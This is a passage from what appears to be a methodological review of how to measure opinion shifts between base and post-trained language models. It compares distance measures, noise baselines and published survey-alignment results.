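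This method allows a check that the others lack, because each politician's real answers are known. The Llama 3.1 70B base model predicted 82% of them correctly on redistribution and 77% on the environment, where always guessing the majority answer would get about 52%, so it was clearly using its training data on those questions. On crime and state security it was right only about a quarter of the time, much worse than a coin toss. Yet on both topics, its average probability of yes across all the politicians was within about 10 percentage points of the share who actually answered yes, so the average alone would have hidden the failure.

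### When a neutral base is not answering

A base model that scores close to neutral may have no lean, or it may be failing to answer the question. Option letters alone are often not enough to determine which.

Liu and colleagues took the strictest position on this by leaving out their base models. They had recorded only the option number with the highest score at the answer position, and the base models nearly always picked the first option. They argue that nobody had trained these models to answer in this format, so the number they pick is not evidence of their values.

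Liu and colleagues were right to discard those answers, but scoring base models may still be possible. Recording only the winning option hides any preference weaker than the pull toward the option listed first. In the earlier example, with a pull of 5 and a preference of 1, the first option wins in both orders, but the preference can still be recovered from the log-odds. It is unknown whether their base models had such a preference.

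Grief-Albert and colleagues provide the best evidence that option-letter probabilities can miss what a base model has learned about public opinion. They tested the Qwen3-14B base model in two ways. When they read the probabilities of the option letters, its answers matched the public's hardly better than an even split would, possibly because the model favoured certain positions in the list of options. In the interview format, the same model distinguished between groups of people fairly well. The differences between its answers as a Democrat, a Republican, a Protestant and so on correlated at 0.75 with the real differences between those groups, which a model picking at random could not achieve.

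That result also helps with a problem that Weeber and colleagues raise. They found that a base model's ratings of the same description vary much more from sample to sample than a post-trained model's, and they warn against reading too much into the base model's ratings. But if a base model simulates many speakers, its answers should vary. Random guessing would also produce variation, so a useful test is to change something that ought to matter, such as the speaker's party, and see whether the answers change in the right direction.

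By these standards, Bladon and Bent's neutral score for the Qwen 2.5 7B base is fairly credible. The model's answer mass was 0.998, they averaged over both orders, and the score barely changed under the strict version of their two-question filter. It would be more credible if the same base also came out neutral in an interview. Fine-tuning the bases in Liu and colleagues' study on the answer format would make them answer, but the training examples would have to contain answers, and if those were opinions, they could change what the researcher wanted to measure.

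## Which distance should be computed between the two sets of answers?

Once both models in a matched pair have answered a question, a researcher has two stance distributions and needs to measure how different they are. Several distance measures are available, and they can rank two post-trained models differently by how far each moved from its base.

In an invented example that shows the disagreements, a question about a new policy has four options, and developers have post-trained two models, A and B, from the same base.

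| | Strong support | Support | Opposition | Strong opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Model A | 5% | 75% | 15% | 5% |
| Model B | 2% | 48% | 48% | 2% |

The base model's answers split evenly between support and opposition. In Model A, 80% of answers are on the support side. Model B still splits evenly but has almost stopped giving strong answers. B's change is pure sharpening, meaning probability concentrates on fewer answers while the average position stays the same. An auditor looking for a political lean would care much more about A's shift than B's.

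### Distances that take no account of option order

Total variation distance is the simplest measure. For each option, take the difference between the two probabilities, drop the sign, add up the results and halve the total:

TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

Model A is 0.45 from the base, and model B is 0.36. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) describes total variation as the share of respondents who would have to change their answers to make the two distributions match.

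The measure is symmetric, so it doesn't matter which model comes first. It stays between 0 and 1 even when a probability is near zero. Its weakness is that it counts every change of answer the same. Santurkar and colleagues describe a survey in which everyone answers "A great deal". A model that always answers "A fair amount" and one that always answers "Not at all" are both at the maximum distance of 1 from that survey.

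Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is based on ratios of probabilities instead of differences:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log₂ [P(i) / Q(i)]

*Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues, 2013) explains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q), as the rate at which evidence builds up against Q when the data come from P. If the base model is writing the answers, each answer gives an observer an average of 0.70 bits of evidence that the writer isn't model A and 0.92 bits that it isn't model B.

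KL divergence isn't symmetric. With the post-trained model as P and the base as Q, it is 0.64 bits for A and 0.52 for B, so A moved further than B. With the base as P, B moved further. The ranking reverses because the base gives strong answers ten times as often as B does, and that ratio counts heavily when the weights P(i) come from the base but very little when they come from B. A paper that reports a KL divergence without saying which model is P omits a detail that could change its ranking.

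KL divergence also has no upper limit, and it becomes infinite if Q gives zero probability to an answer that P sometimes gives. This happens easily with sampled replies. In a sample of 100 replies from model B, there is about a one in four chance that at least one of the two strong options never appears, which makes the divergence from the base infinite. A researcher can avoid this by adding a small constant to every option, but the result then depends on the constant. In the example, making the constant ten times smaller adds about 0.66 bits to the divergence for each missing option.

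The penalty in PPO is usually a KL divergence. Zero probabilities are less of a problem there because a language model gives nearly every token some probability. But when the divergence is summed over a whole reply, it also reflects changes in wording and format.

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the infinities by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

JS(P,Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

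Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between the base model and model A, then shows an observer one answer from the chosen model. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is how much the observer learns from that answer, on average, about which model it came from. It is 0.160 bits for A and 0.154 for B. The measure is symmetric, always finite, and between 0 and 1 when the logarithms are base 2.

The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.40 for A and 0.39 for B. Like total variation but unlike the divergence, the distance obeys the triangle inequality, so it can go into bounds such as the one on contaminated base models.

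The two names are often confused. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) uses "JSD" for the divergence, while *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) uses it for the distance. Model A's shift would be 0.16 as a divergence and 0.40 as a distance. Using natural logarithms instead of base 2 would lower both values and reduce the maximum distance from 1 to 0.83.

Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) caution in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* that rare answers also have a large effect on the Jensen-Shannon distance. On a yes-or-no question, a move from 50% to 52% yes gives a distance of about 0.017. A move from 0% to 2% gives 0.10, about six times as much, although the total variation distance is 0.02 in both cases.

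The more serious problem for contested questions is that the Jensen-Shannon distances are nearly equal, at 0.40 and 0.39, even though one model took a side and the other became more moderate on both sides. The distance should always be reported with a measure of direction.

### Using the order of the options

The 1-Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the least amount of movement that turns one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how many steps it travels. For ordered options it is easy to compute from running totals:

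W(P,Q) = Σ |F_P(i) − F_Q(i)|, for i from 1 to N − 1

Here F(i) is the probability of option i or any option before it, and N is the number of options. The base model's values of F are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80, and model A's are 0.05, 0.80 and 0.95. The gaps between them are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.15, which add up to 0.60 steps. Model B's gaps from the base are 0.18, 0 and 0.18, which add up to 0.36 steps.

The measure is symmetric and stable near zero, and its maximum is N − 1 steps. Dividing by that maximum, as Santurkar and colleagues do, would put A at 0.20 and B at 0.12. In their example with "A great deal", the two models are one step and three steps from the survey by this measure.

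This works only if the options have an order and the steps between them are roughly equal. Merzlyakova and colleagues judged that only about 40% of the answer sets in Santurkar and colleagues' Pew questions are clearly ordered. One question asks whether men or women in high office are better at being honest, with "No difference" as the third option. Numbering those options 1, 2 and 3 would put "No difference" furthest from "Men are better", which makes no sense. In such cases, Santurkar and colleagues place a final "neither" option at the average of the others. They compare refusals separately because a refusal has no place on the scale. Elle's rule of using Wasserstein distance for ordered options and Jensen-Shannon distance for the rest is a good default.

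Wasserstein distance separates A from B better than the other distances, but it doesn't show which way the model moved. A mirror image of model A, with 75% on opposition, would be as far from the base as A is by every distance discussed so far.

### Measures with a sign

For ordered options, the simplest measure of direction is the change in mean position. If the options are numbered from 1 to 4, the base model's mean is 2.5. Model A's mean is 2.2, so it moved 0.3 steps towards support. Model B's mean is still 2.5.

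Comparing the change in mean with the Wasserstein distance shows how much of the movement cancelled out. Model A's "support" option gained 15 points from each of the other three. The points from opposition moved one step towards support and those from strong opposition moved two, for a total of 0.45 steps. The points from strong support moved 0.15 steps the other way. Adding the two movements gives the Wasserstein distance of 0.60, and subtracting them gives the change in mean of 0.30. When the two figures are equal, all the movement went one way.

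A log-odds difference compares two sides:

Δ = ln[p′ / (1 − p′)] − ln[p / (1 − p)]

Here p is the base model's probability of support and p′ is the post-trained model's. If strong and ordinary support are counted together, model A went from 50% to 80%, a log-odds difference of 1.39, and model B's difference is 0. Swapping the base and post-trained models reverses the sign. The measure has no upper or lower limit, and the order of the options matters only for deciding which side each one belongs to.

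Log-odds help separate a preference from a pull towards the first option, as with Bladon and Bent's country pairs. But they exaggerate changes near 0% and 100%. Hardly any user would notice support rising from 0.1% to 1%, yet in log-odds that is a change of 2.3, as large as a rise from 50% to 91%.

Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. But the log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 from one biography to another, so the change almost never altered the answer. It flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than harmless rewording did. Auditors who counted changed answers would probably have dismissed the bias, even though it was real. Reporting only the log-odds would have made it sound much more consequential than it was.

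Options without an order have no mean position. Rennard and Xypolopoulos instead write a shift as a list of changes, one per option, and compare two such lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The shifts of models A and B have a similarity of 0.58, because both lost strong answers and gained ordinary support. But even a high similarity may mean little, since in their study of simulated survey respondents, a model's errors about one demographic group typically had a similarity of 0.84 to its errors about an unrelated one.

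### Measuring sharpening

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads over the options:

H(P) = −Σ P(i) log₂ P(i)

Entropy runs from 0 to 2 bits when there are four options, without the normalising that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied. The base model's entropy is 1.97 bits. Model A's is 0.82 bits lower and model B's is 0.73 bits lower, so both models' answers became more concentrated. The change in entropy reverses sign if the models swap places, but the sign doesn't show whether answers moved toward support or opposition. Reordering the options doesn't change entropy, and near-zero probabilities contribute almost nothing to it. Small samples tend to make entropy look too low, as DeDeo and colleagues point out, because they miss rare answers.

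Post-training can make a model's answers much more concentrated even where there is nothing to disagree about. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 matched pairs of base and post-trained models on choosing a number. With 30 numbers to choose from, several base models spread their probability almost evenly. In one pair, the base model's most likely answer was 17, with a probability of 0.178. The post-trained model chose 15 with a probability of 0.993, so the base model's most likely answer didn't predict where the probability would concentrate.

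If something similar happens on a policy question, sharpening is hard to distinguish from taking a side. A model that starts from an even split and collapses onto one answer must land on one side, because a four-step scale has no middle option. Users would encounter that lean even if nothing in the post-training favoured that side.

This table collects the results for the example. Changes in mean position and log-odds are positive towards support.

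| Measure | Model A | Model B | Symmetric? | Range with four options | Uses order? | Near-zero probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.45 | 0.36 | Yes | 0 to 1 | No | Stable |
| KL divergence, base as P (bits) | 0.70 | 0.92 | No | 0 to infinity | No | Can be infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon distance (base 2) | 0.40 | 0.39 | Yes | 0 to 1 | No | Finite, but rare answers count heavily |
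| Wasserstein (steps) | 0.60 | 0.36 | Yes | 0 to 3 | Yes | Stable |
| Change in mean (steps) | +0.30 | 0 | Sign reverses | −3 to 3 | Yes | Stable |
| Log-odds difference | +1.39 | 0 | Sign reverses | Unlimited | Only in choosing sides | Can be infinite |
| Entropy change (bits) | −0.82 | −0.73 | Sign reverses | −2 to 2 | No | Stable, but small samples bias it |

### From one question to many

A study with 60 questions has 60 pairs of distributions, which researchers usually want to summarize in one number. They can compute a distance for each question and average the distances, as Grief-Albert and colleagues do, or they can average each model's answers over all the questions and compute one distance between the averages. The results can be very different, because shifts in opposite directions on different questions cancel when the answers are averaged.

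Suppose the base gives the same even split on a tax question and a policing question. A post-trained model answers the tax question like model A, with 75% on support, and the policing question like A's mirror image, with 75% on opposition. The total variation is 0.45 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.60 steps on each question, and therefore on average. But if the model's answers are averaged before the distance is computed, the result is (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). This is only 0.30 from the base on either measure, and its mean position is the same as the base's. The averaged answers look like pure sharpening, although the model took a side on both questions.

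For total variation and Wasserstein, the distance between the averaged answers is never larger than the average of the distances on each question. If it is much smaller, the model moved in different directions on different questions. Averaging the answers also requires a common scale. If support for the tax is a left-wing position and support for more policing is a right-wing one, the researcher has to reverse the scale for one of them before the average can measure a shift to the left or right.

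Merzlyakova and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in a test of gender stereotypes. They asked three post-trained models to rate their agreement with statements on ambiguous cases. The average bias scores were close to zero because many ratings strongly endorsed a stereotype and others strongly rejected one.

Averaging the distances also hides how the change is distributed across questions. A mean total variation of 0.10 could come from a small change on every question, or from a complete reversal on one question in ten and no change on the others. A paper should therefore show the spread of distances and name the questions whose answers changed most.

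### How much distance noise produces

Even when a model is compared with itself, the distance measured from sampled replies is almost always above zero. In one run of 100 replies, 18 might express "strong support", and in the next run 23 might. Signed differences like these average out over many runs, but distances are never negative, so their average stays above zero.

If the base model in the example answered 100 times and then another 100 times, the total variation between the two runs would average about 0.10. The average would be about 0.03 with 1,000 answers in each run, and 0.41 with five, nearly as large as model A's real shift.

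Averaging over more questions doesn't remove the upward bias, since every question has the same bias. A study that compared the base model with itself on 59 such questions, with 100 replies each time, would report an average distance of about 0.10 with a narrow margin of error.

Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, recommends a permutation test to deal with this. For a matched pair, it would work as follows:

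1. Compute the distance between the base's replies and the post-trained model's.
2. Put all the replies in one pool, shuffle them, and deal them out into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the distance between the two groups, and repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Count how often a shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one.

If shuffled replies rarely produce such a large distance, noise is a poor explanation for it. In Hung's simulations with no real difference, the test gave a false alarm about 5% of the time, as it should. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which compares models' answers with and without group pressure, uses 20,000 shuffles per test.

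Hung also suggests reporting the excess, which is the measured distance minus the average shuffled one, but cautions that it is a biased estimate of the true distance. It is too low for large shifts. With 100 replies from the base and 100 from model A, the measured total variation would average almost exactly the true 0.45, because differences that large rarely change sign by chance. The shuffled distances would average about 0.09, so the excess would be only 0.36. It is better to report both distances without subtracting.

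Some studies estimate noise by splitting one model's replies in half and measuring the distance between the halves. Hung objects that the halves are smaller than the samples in the real comparison, so the noise is different. For distances like these, the estimate would usually be too large.

Reading the option probabilities directly avoids sampling noise, but the same weights can still give slightly different probabilities depending on how the software groups and processes requests. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) shows that this variation systematically inflates the estimated distance between two models unless the researcher scores the same text several times and averages the results.

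### Rewording the questions

Repeated samples show how much a model's answers vary for one exact wording. Users would word the question differently, and the answers may depend on the wording, so the baseline has to include variation across rewordings.

When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. It also changed its answer in 14.1% when they paraphrased a single sentence instead, so the first figure is weak evidence of gender bias. In another experiment, on medical triage, 14 of 24 comparisons showed larger changes than repeated sampling could explain, but only 2 of those 14 remained significant against a baseline of paraphrases.

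Using only one wording can also exaggerate how much post-training sharpens a model's distribution of answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked the post-trained Qwen 2.5 7B to name a top policy priority 200 times. With a fixed prompt, the entropy of its answers was equivalent to about eight equally likely answers. When each request used one of ten paraphrases at random, that number rose to about 63. Changing only spaces and punctuation made almost no difference. The model gave a fairly narrow set of answers to each wording, but the set changed with the wording.

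For a matched pair, a researcher can write about ten rewordings of each question and give them all to both models. The next step is to compute the average distance between different wordings within the base, the same within the post-trained model, and the average distance between the two models across different wordings:

excess = between models − ½ (within base + within post-trained)

If the two models respond to the rewordings in the same way, the excess averages zero. Sampling noise cancels too, as long as every wording gets the same number of replies from each model. Like Hung's excess, this one tests whether a shift exceeds the noise, while the distance itself still measures the size of the shift.

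The rewordings should be ones people would accept as the same question. In Yang and colleagues' triage experiment, the share of changed answers on one question rose from 6% to 14% as paraphrases went from changing 5% of the tokens to 60%. Heavy rewording could therefore hide a real shift.

Baseline variation also has to be measured in both models, and preferably on each topic. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, compared answers to related questions within a topic, using a version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence that would reach about 0.46 if a model completely reversed its answers. The post-trained Llama 3 70B scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, while its base model scored about 0.2 and 0.1. A single estimate of baseline variation for all topics would have been far too low for euthanasia and too high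 for women's rights.

Moore and colleagues conclude that base models are generally more consistent than post-trained ones. This may be partly because the study uses the probabilities of option letters, and by that measure a base model that always gives every option equal probability would be perfectly consistent on any question.

### Bootstrapping over questions

Bootstrapping estimates how much the result depends on which questions the survey included. From a list of 59 per-question distances, the researcher draws 59 at random, allowing repeats, and averages them. The researcher does this 2,000 times, as Grief-Albert and colleagues did, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. If the distances have a standard deviation of 0.20, the interval extends about 0.05 on either side of the mean.

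Each drawn question should keep all its data, including both models' answers and every rewording. If a survey has many similar questions on each of a few topics, drawing whole topics is better than drawing individual questions, because 50 questions about immigration don't provide 50 independent pieces of evidence.

This interval doesn't test whether there was any shift. Distances can't be negative, so the interval will nearly always exclude zero, even when a model is compared with itself. Hung shows that resampling the replies within each question doesn't solve this, because the original replies already contain the noise. The change in mean position or log-odds can be positive or negative, so an interval for it that excludes zero is evidence of an overall shift in one direction.

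DeDeo and colleagues are more optimistic about using a bootstrap to remove the bias. They double the measured Jensen-Shannon divergence and subtract the average divergence from resampled data. Hung warns that such a correction can behave badly near zero and even give negative distances. Both positions are reasonable, because how well the correction works depends on the measure. Near zero, the Jensen-Shannon divergence grows like the square of the differences, so the correction removes nearly all the bias on average. Total variation grows like the differences themselves, and the correction removes only about 40% of its bias when the two models are identical.

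For most contested questions, a sensible minimum is total variation or Wasserstein distance for the size of the shift, a signed measure for its direction, and a baseline from rewordings of the same question.

| Question about the shift | Suitable measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| What share of answers would have to change? | Total variation | A one-step change counts as much as a reversal |
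| How far did answers move along a scale? | Wasserstein distance | The options need a real order |
| Towards which side did they move? | Change in mean position, or log-odds difference for two sides | Opposite moves cancel across questions |
| Did a weak preference change under a strong pull towards one option? | Log-odds difference | Tiny changes near 0% or 100% look large |
| Did answers gather on fewer options? | Entropy change | A single wording can understate the spread |
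| How different are two sets of unordered answers, including rare ones? | Jensen-Shannon distance | It barely separates taking a side from sharpening |
| How quickly could an observer rule out one of the models? | KL divergence | Zeros make it infinite, and the order of the models matters |
| Is the shift larger than noise? | Permutation test and a baseline from rewordings | Sampling noise alone is too low a bar |
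| How much does the result depend on the choice of questions? | Bootstrap over questions or topics | The interval doesn't remove the upward bias |

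## How large is the shift on opinion surveys?

Survey studies rarely publish the distance between a base model and its post-trained version. They usually publish each model's distance from people, which is enough to calculate a minimum distance between the two models. Most also find that base models are closer to the public than post-trained models, but much of that closeness may come from how evenly base models spread their answers.

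### The 2023 studies

Santurkar and colleagues gave their Pew questions to four base models and five post-trained models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They scored each model's closeness to a group from 0 to 1 by dividing the Wasserstein distance by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1. All nine models were further from the US population as a whole than any of the 60 demographic groups was.

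OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.792 for closeness to political moderates, and the post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.705. The drop was larger for very conservative people (0.772 to 0.661) than for liberals (0.774 to 0.721). AI21's post-training hardly changed the scores. Its j1-grande model went from 0.810 to 0.804 for moderates. The companies described their models incompletely, so davinci may not be the exact base of text-davinci-003.

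On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Santurkar and colleagues tested whether it was giving the most common answer of some group by mathematically sharpening each group's real answers until the most common one dominated. The model's answers resembled the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates. For example, it put over 99% of its probability on approving of Joe Biden, a level of approval that few groups of real Democrats would match.

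*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to 2,556 questions from international surveys. It tested one post-trained model, from Anthropic, and found that the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. This model's answers, too, were often far more concentrated on one option than people's were. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

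Durmus and colleagues had no base model to compare against, so they couldn't say how much of this came from post-training. They varied the amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback and found no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. But this doesn't rule out a large shift, because a model's answers can move far from every country's and still be closest to the same country's.

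### Before and after on the same questions

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared base and post-trained models on 741 of the international questions, all answered by people in both the United States and Japan. To get the base models to reply with a letter, each prompt began with a few example questions, on subjects such as voting and cleaning the house, with randomly chosen answers. The team averaged the probability of each answer letter over five versions of the prompt. They then computed the Jensen-Shannon distance between these averages and people's actual answers on each question, and averaged the distances across questions.

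This table gives each model's distance from US respondents and the average entropy of its answers. The respondents' answers had an entropy of 0.99.

| Base and post-trained model | Distance, base | Distance, post-trained | Entropy, base | Entropy, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | 0.43 | 0.56 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| Llama 2 13B and its chat version | 0.37 | 0.53 | 1.19 | 0.51 |
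| Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA and Alpaca | 0.38 | 0.41 | 1.38 | 1.15 |
| LLaMA and Tulu | 0.38 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002 and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.24 | 0.76 |

Every post-trained model's answers were further from Americans' answers than its base model's were. The GPT-3 row is weak evidence because OpenAI had withdrawn the original models, and nobody outside the company could confirm that davinci-002 was the base of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Alpaca and Tulu aren't matched pairs with LLaMA either, since outside researchers made them. But they show how much the post-training recipe matters, because one recipe added 0.03 to the distance from Americans and the other added 0.14 with the same base.

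Entropy fell after post-training in every row, and by about half or more in both Llama 2 models. The base models spread their answers more widely than Americans do, and all the post-trained models except Alpaca spread them less widely than Americans do. Sorensen and colleagues don't describe reordering the options, so some of the base models' spread may come from a bias towards particular answer letters.

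### A minimum for the distance between the two models

The distances in the table are all distances from people, but the triangle inequality also sets a minimum for the distance between the two models. With B for the base model's answers to a question, P for the post-trained model's and H for the human answers, it reads:

d(P,H) ≤ d(P,B) + d(B,H)

Subtracting d(B,H) from both sides gives the minimum:

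d(B,P) ≥ d(P,H) − d(B,H)

This holds on every question, so it also holds for averages over questions. The average distance between base and chat model is at least 0.56 − 0.43, or 0.13, for Llama 2 7B and at least 0.16 for Llama 2 13B. Americans and Japanese are 0.26 apart by the same measure.

H can be any population, and the most informative minimum is the largest one. For Gemma 7B, the American figures give a minimum of 0.16. The distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51, a difference of 0.18, so the two Gemma models are at least 0.18 apart. The same method works with Santurkar and colleagues' scores. Using very conservative respondents as H shows that davinci and text-davinci-003 are at least 0.11 apart on a scale with a maximum of 1, while using liberals gives a minimum of only 0.05.

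The true distance between the models can be much larger than the minimum. In an invented example, the public splits 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% over four options. A base model gives each option 25%, and its post-trained version gives 90% to the public's favourite and splits the rest evenly. By total variation, the base model is 0.30 from the public and the post-trained model is 0.40, so the two models must be at least 0.10 apart, but their actual distance is 0.65.

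Researchers who have both sets of probabilities can compute the distance between the models without running them again. If they publish only distances from people, they could at least give them for each question. A post-trained model may be further from people than its base on some questions and closer on others, and these differences cancel in the averages. Averaging the absolute differences would give a higher minimum for the distance between the models.

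### Interviews and estimates

Grief-Albert and colleagues provide the most detailed recent comparison of matched pairs. They tested three pairs (Qwen3-14B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B) on 59 four-option questions about economic inequality that Pew asked in 2019. The models answered each question under seven conditions: with no group specified, and as a Democrat, a Republican, someone very liberal, someone very conservative, someone with an upper income and a Protestant.

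The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers, measured in steps along the four-option scale. It includes results for when the models answered as interview participants and when they estimated what share of people would choose each option.

| Pair | Interview, base | Interview, post-trained | Estimate, base | Estimate, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
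| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

The base models were closer to people in every interview comparison. In the estimation task, the post-trained models did clearly better in the Qwen and Olmo 32B pairs, and the Olmo 7B pair was nearly tied. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which has no public base, gave the best estimates, with an error of 0.267.

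Based on the interview figures, the average shift was at least 0.25 steps for Qwen, 0.16 for Olmo 7B and 0.20 for Olmo 32B. The minimum varied widely between conditions. When Qwen answered as a very conservative person, the post-trained model's error was 1.021 steps and the base model's was 0.503, so their answers were at least half a step apart. When no group was specified, the minimum was 0.25 steps for Qwen and 0.04 for Olmo 7B.

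Some of this may come from the set-up, because the two models in each pair had different prompts. When no group was specified, the post-trained models' instructions were to give replies that "reflect the full range of American opinion". Grief-Albert and colleagues also sampled the post-trained models at a temperature of 1.5, which makes unlikely words more likely, to get more varied replies. Both choices should have increased variety, yet the post-trained models' replies still shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word sequences with one another as the base models' replies did.

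This lack of variety explains much of the reversal between the two tasks. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested 100 combinations of a survey question and an imagined respondent, asking each one 50 times. In 57 of them, the answer was the same every time. If a model nearly always gives the same answer, repeated interviews won't reproduce a 55 to 45 split in public opinion, but the model can still write "55%" when asked to estimate the split.

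Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model is an assistant character playing a Democrat, and that answering through this one character narrows the range of replies. They acknowledge the simpler explanation that post-training makes all output less varied, and their data can't distinguish between the two.

Post-trained models don't always give better estimates, either. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) had OLMo 2 7B models state the distribution of answers in words. Post-training moved the stated distributions closer to people's answers on the World Values Survey, but further from them on the Pew questions and another survey.

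### Do base models represent people better?

The interview and answer-letter results could mean that base models have absorbed the range of views in their training text, and that post-training destroys some of this. They could also mean that base models give fairly flat answers, which are never very far from those of a population that disagrees. In the invented example, the base model had no information about the public, yet it scored better than a model that correctly picked the most popular answer. This second reading is a serious possibility because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models split almost evenly on census questions once the order of the options is averaged out.

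In Santurkar and colleagues' tables, ada, the smallest base model in the study, was the closest model to every income group and every political group. When prompted to answer as a member of a group, most models moved somewhat closer to that group, but ada didn't. A small model that resembles all these groups and doesn't respond to the prompt is probably just spreading its answers nearly evenly across the options.

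In a more direct test, Sorensen and colleagues randomly shuffled each model's probabilities among the options, which keeps the entropy the same but removes any information about which options people prefer. Even after shuffling, the Llama 2 7B base model's answers were at a distance of 0.51 from Americans' answers, still closer than the real chat model's at 0.56. The same was true of Llama 2 13B and Gemma 7B.

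Spread alone could produce the base models' whole advantage in three pairs of models, because the advantage was at least as large when the answers were shuffled. With the real answers, the Llama 2 7B base model was 0.13 closer to Americans than the chat model. With both sets of answers shuffled, it was 0.15 closer. For Llama 2 13B and Gemma 7B, the advantage was 0.16 with both real and shuffled answers.

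Both the base and chat models contained some information about people. Shuffling increased the distance from Americans by 0.08 for the Llama 2 7B base model and 0.10 for its chat version. In each of the other two pairs, the increase was the same for both models. Distances aren't strictly additive, so these subtractions are only a rough guide, but they don't suggest that the chat models had lost information about which answers Americans prefer.

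Grief-Albert and colleagues compared their interview results with an even split, which puts 25% on every option. By total variation, the even split was closer to people's answers than the base model was in 10 of the 21 combinations of model and condition. The base models were closer than the even split in all six comparisons with Democrats and very liberal people, but farther away in all six with Republicans and very conservative people.

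The main reason is that Republicans disagreed with each other on these questions more than Democrats did, so an even split was closer to Republicans' answers (a distance of 0.250) than to Democrats' (0.325). The base models' errors differed much less between the two parties. The post-trained models had larger errors than the even split in all 21 comparisons.

The base models beat the even split in 20 of 21 comparisons when scored by Wasserstein distance. This is better evidence that they contain information about opinion, but it isn't conclusive, because a model could beat the even split just by avoiding the extreme options. The even split puts half its probability on the two extremes, which Wasserstein distance penalises heavily when most people choose the middle options. A harder test would use the average human distribution over all 59 questions as the baseline prediction for each question.

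The base models' match to the real differences between groups is harder to explain by flat answers, because completely flat answers would have no differences to correlate. Grief-Albert and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 for the Qwen base and 0.68 and 0.61 for the two Olmo bases. For the post-trained models, in the same order, the correlations were 0.54, 0.35 and 0.59. The correlation barely changed in the largest pair, Olmo 32B, so post-training there greatly exaggerated the differences between groups but hardly changed which groups were furthest apart.

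### Where people agree and where they don't

If flatness explains much of the base models' advantage, they should do best on questions where people disagree. *SimBench* (2025) did find that base models were more accurate on questions where human answers were widely spread, while post-trained models were more accurate where people mostly agreed. An even split across the answer options would also be most accurate on the questions that divide people most. A base model can therefore look most representative on contested questions even if it has little information about the public.

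Base models also spread their answers fairly evenly when a question doesn't call for an opinion. In the number-choosing test in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, all 15 pairs moved further from an even split after post-training. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compared models on several sets of human answers and a set of artificial random draws, and found that post-trained models were further from the target distribution than base models on every task. However, the base models put only about half their probability on valid answers, so a comparison that rescales the probabilities of those answers covers only about half of what a base model would write.

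Ziaei (2026) looked at individual respondents as well as whole populations in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*. Each model received a description of a real World Values Survey participant from one of 12 countries and predicted that person's answers to six questions. Ziaei took each model's most likely answer instead of sampling, so any spread had to come from the model answering differently for different people.

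For Llama 3.1 70B, the base model's predictions had a standard deviation 1.22 times that of the real answers, compared with 0.71 times for Meta's post-trained version. The base model was closer to the real populations, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.52 steps against 0.60, although the margins of error overlap widely. But it was no better at predicting individuals, getting 50.3% of answers right against the post-trained model's 50.7%. Always giving each question's most common answer would have scored 52.6%. The base model's errors were also larger, averaging 1.12 steps per answer against 0.92. It matched the populations better partly because those errors went in many directions.

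*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) argues that sharpening can't be the whole explanation, because only concentrating probability on the answer that was already most likely should keep accuracy the same or raise it. In its comparisons, the base model almost always predicted human behaviour more accurately than the post-trained model.

That is a good test, and Ziaei's pair passes it, since accuracy rose very slightly. But a fall in accuracy wouldn't rule out sharpening altogether, because the number-choosing experiments showed that probability can concentrate on an answer that wasn't the base model's most probable one.

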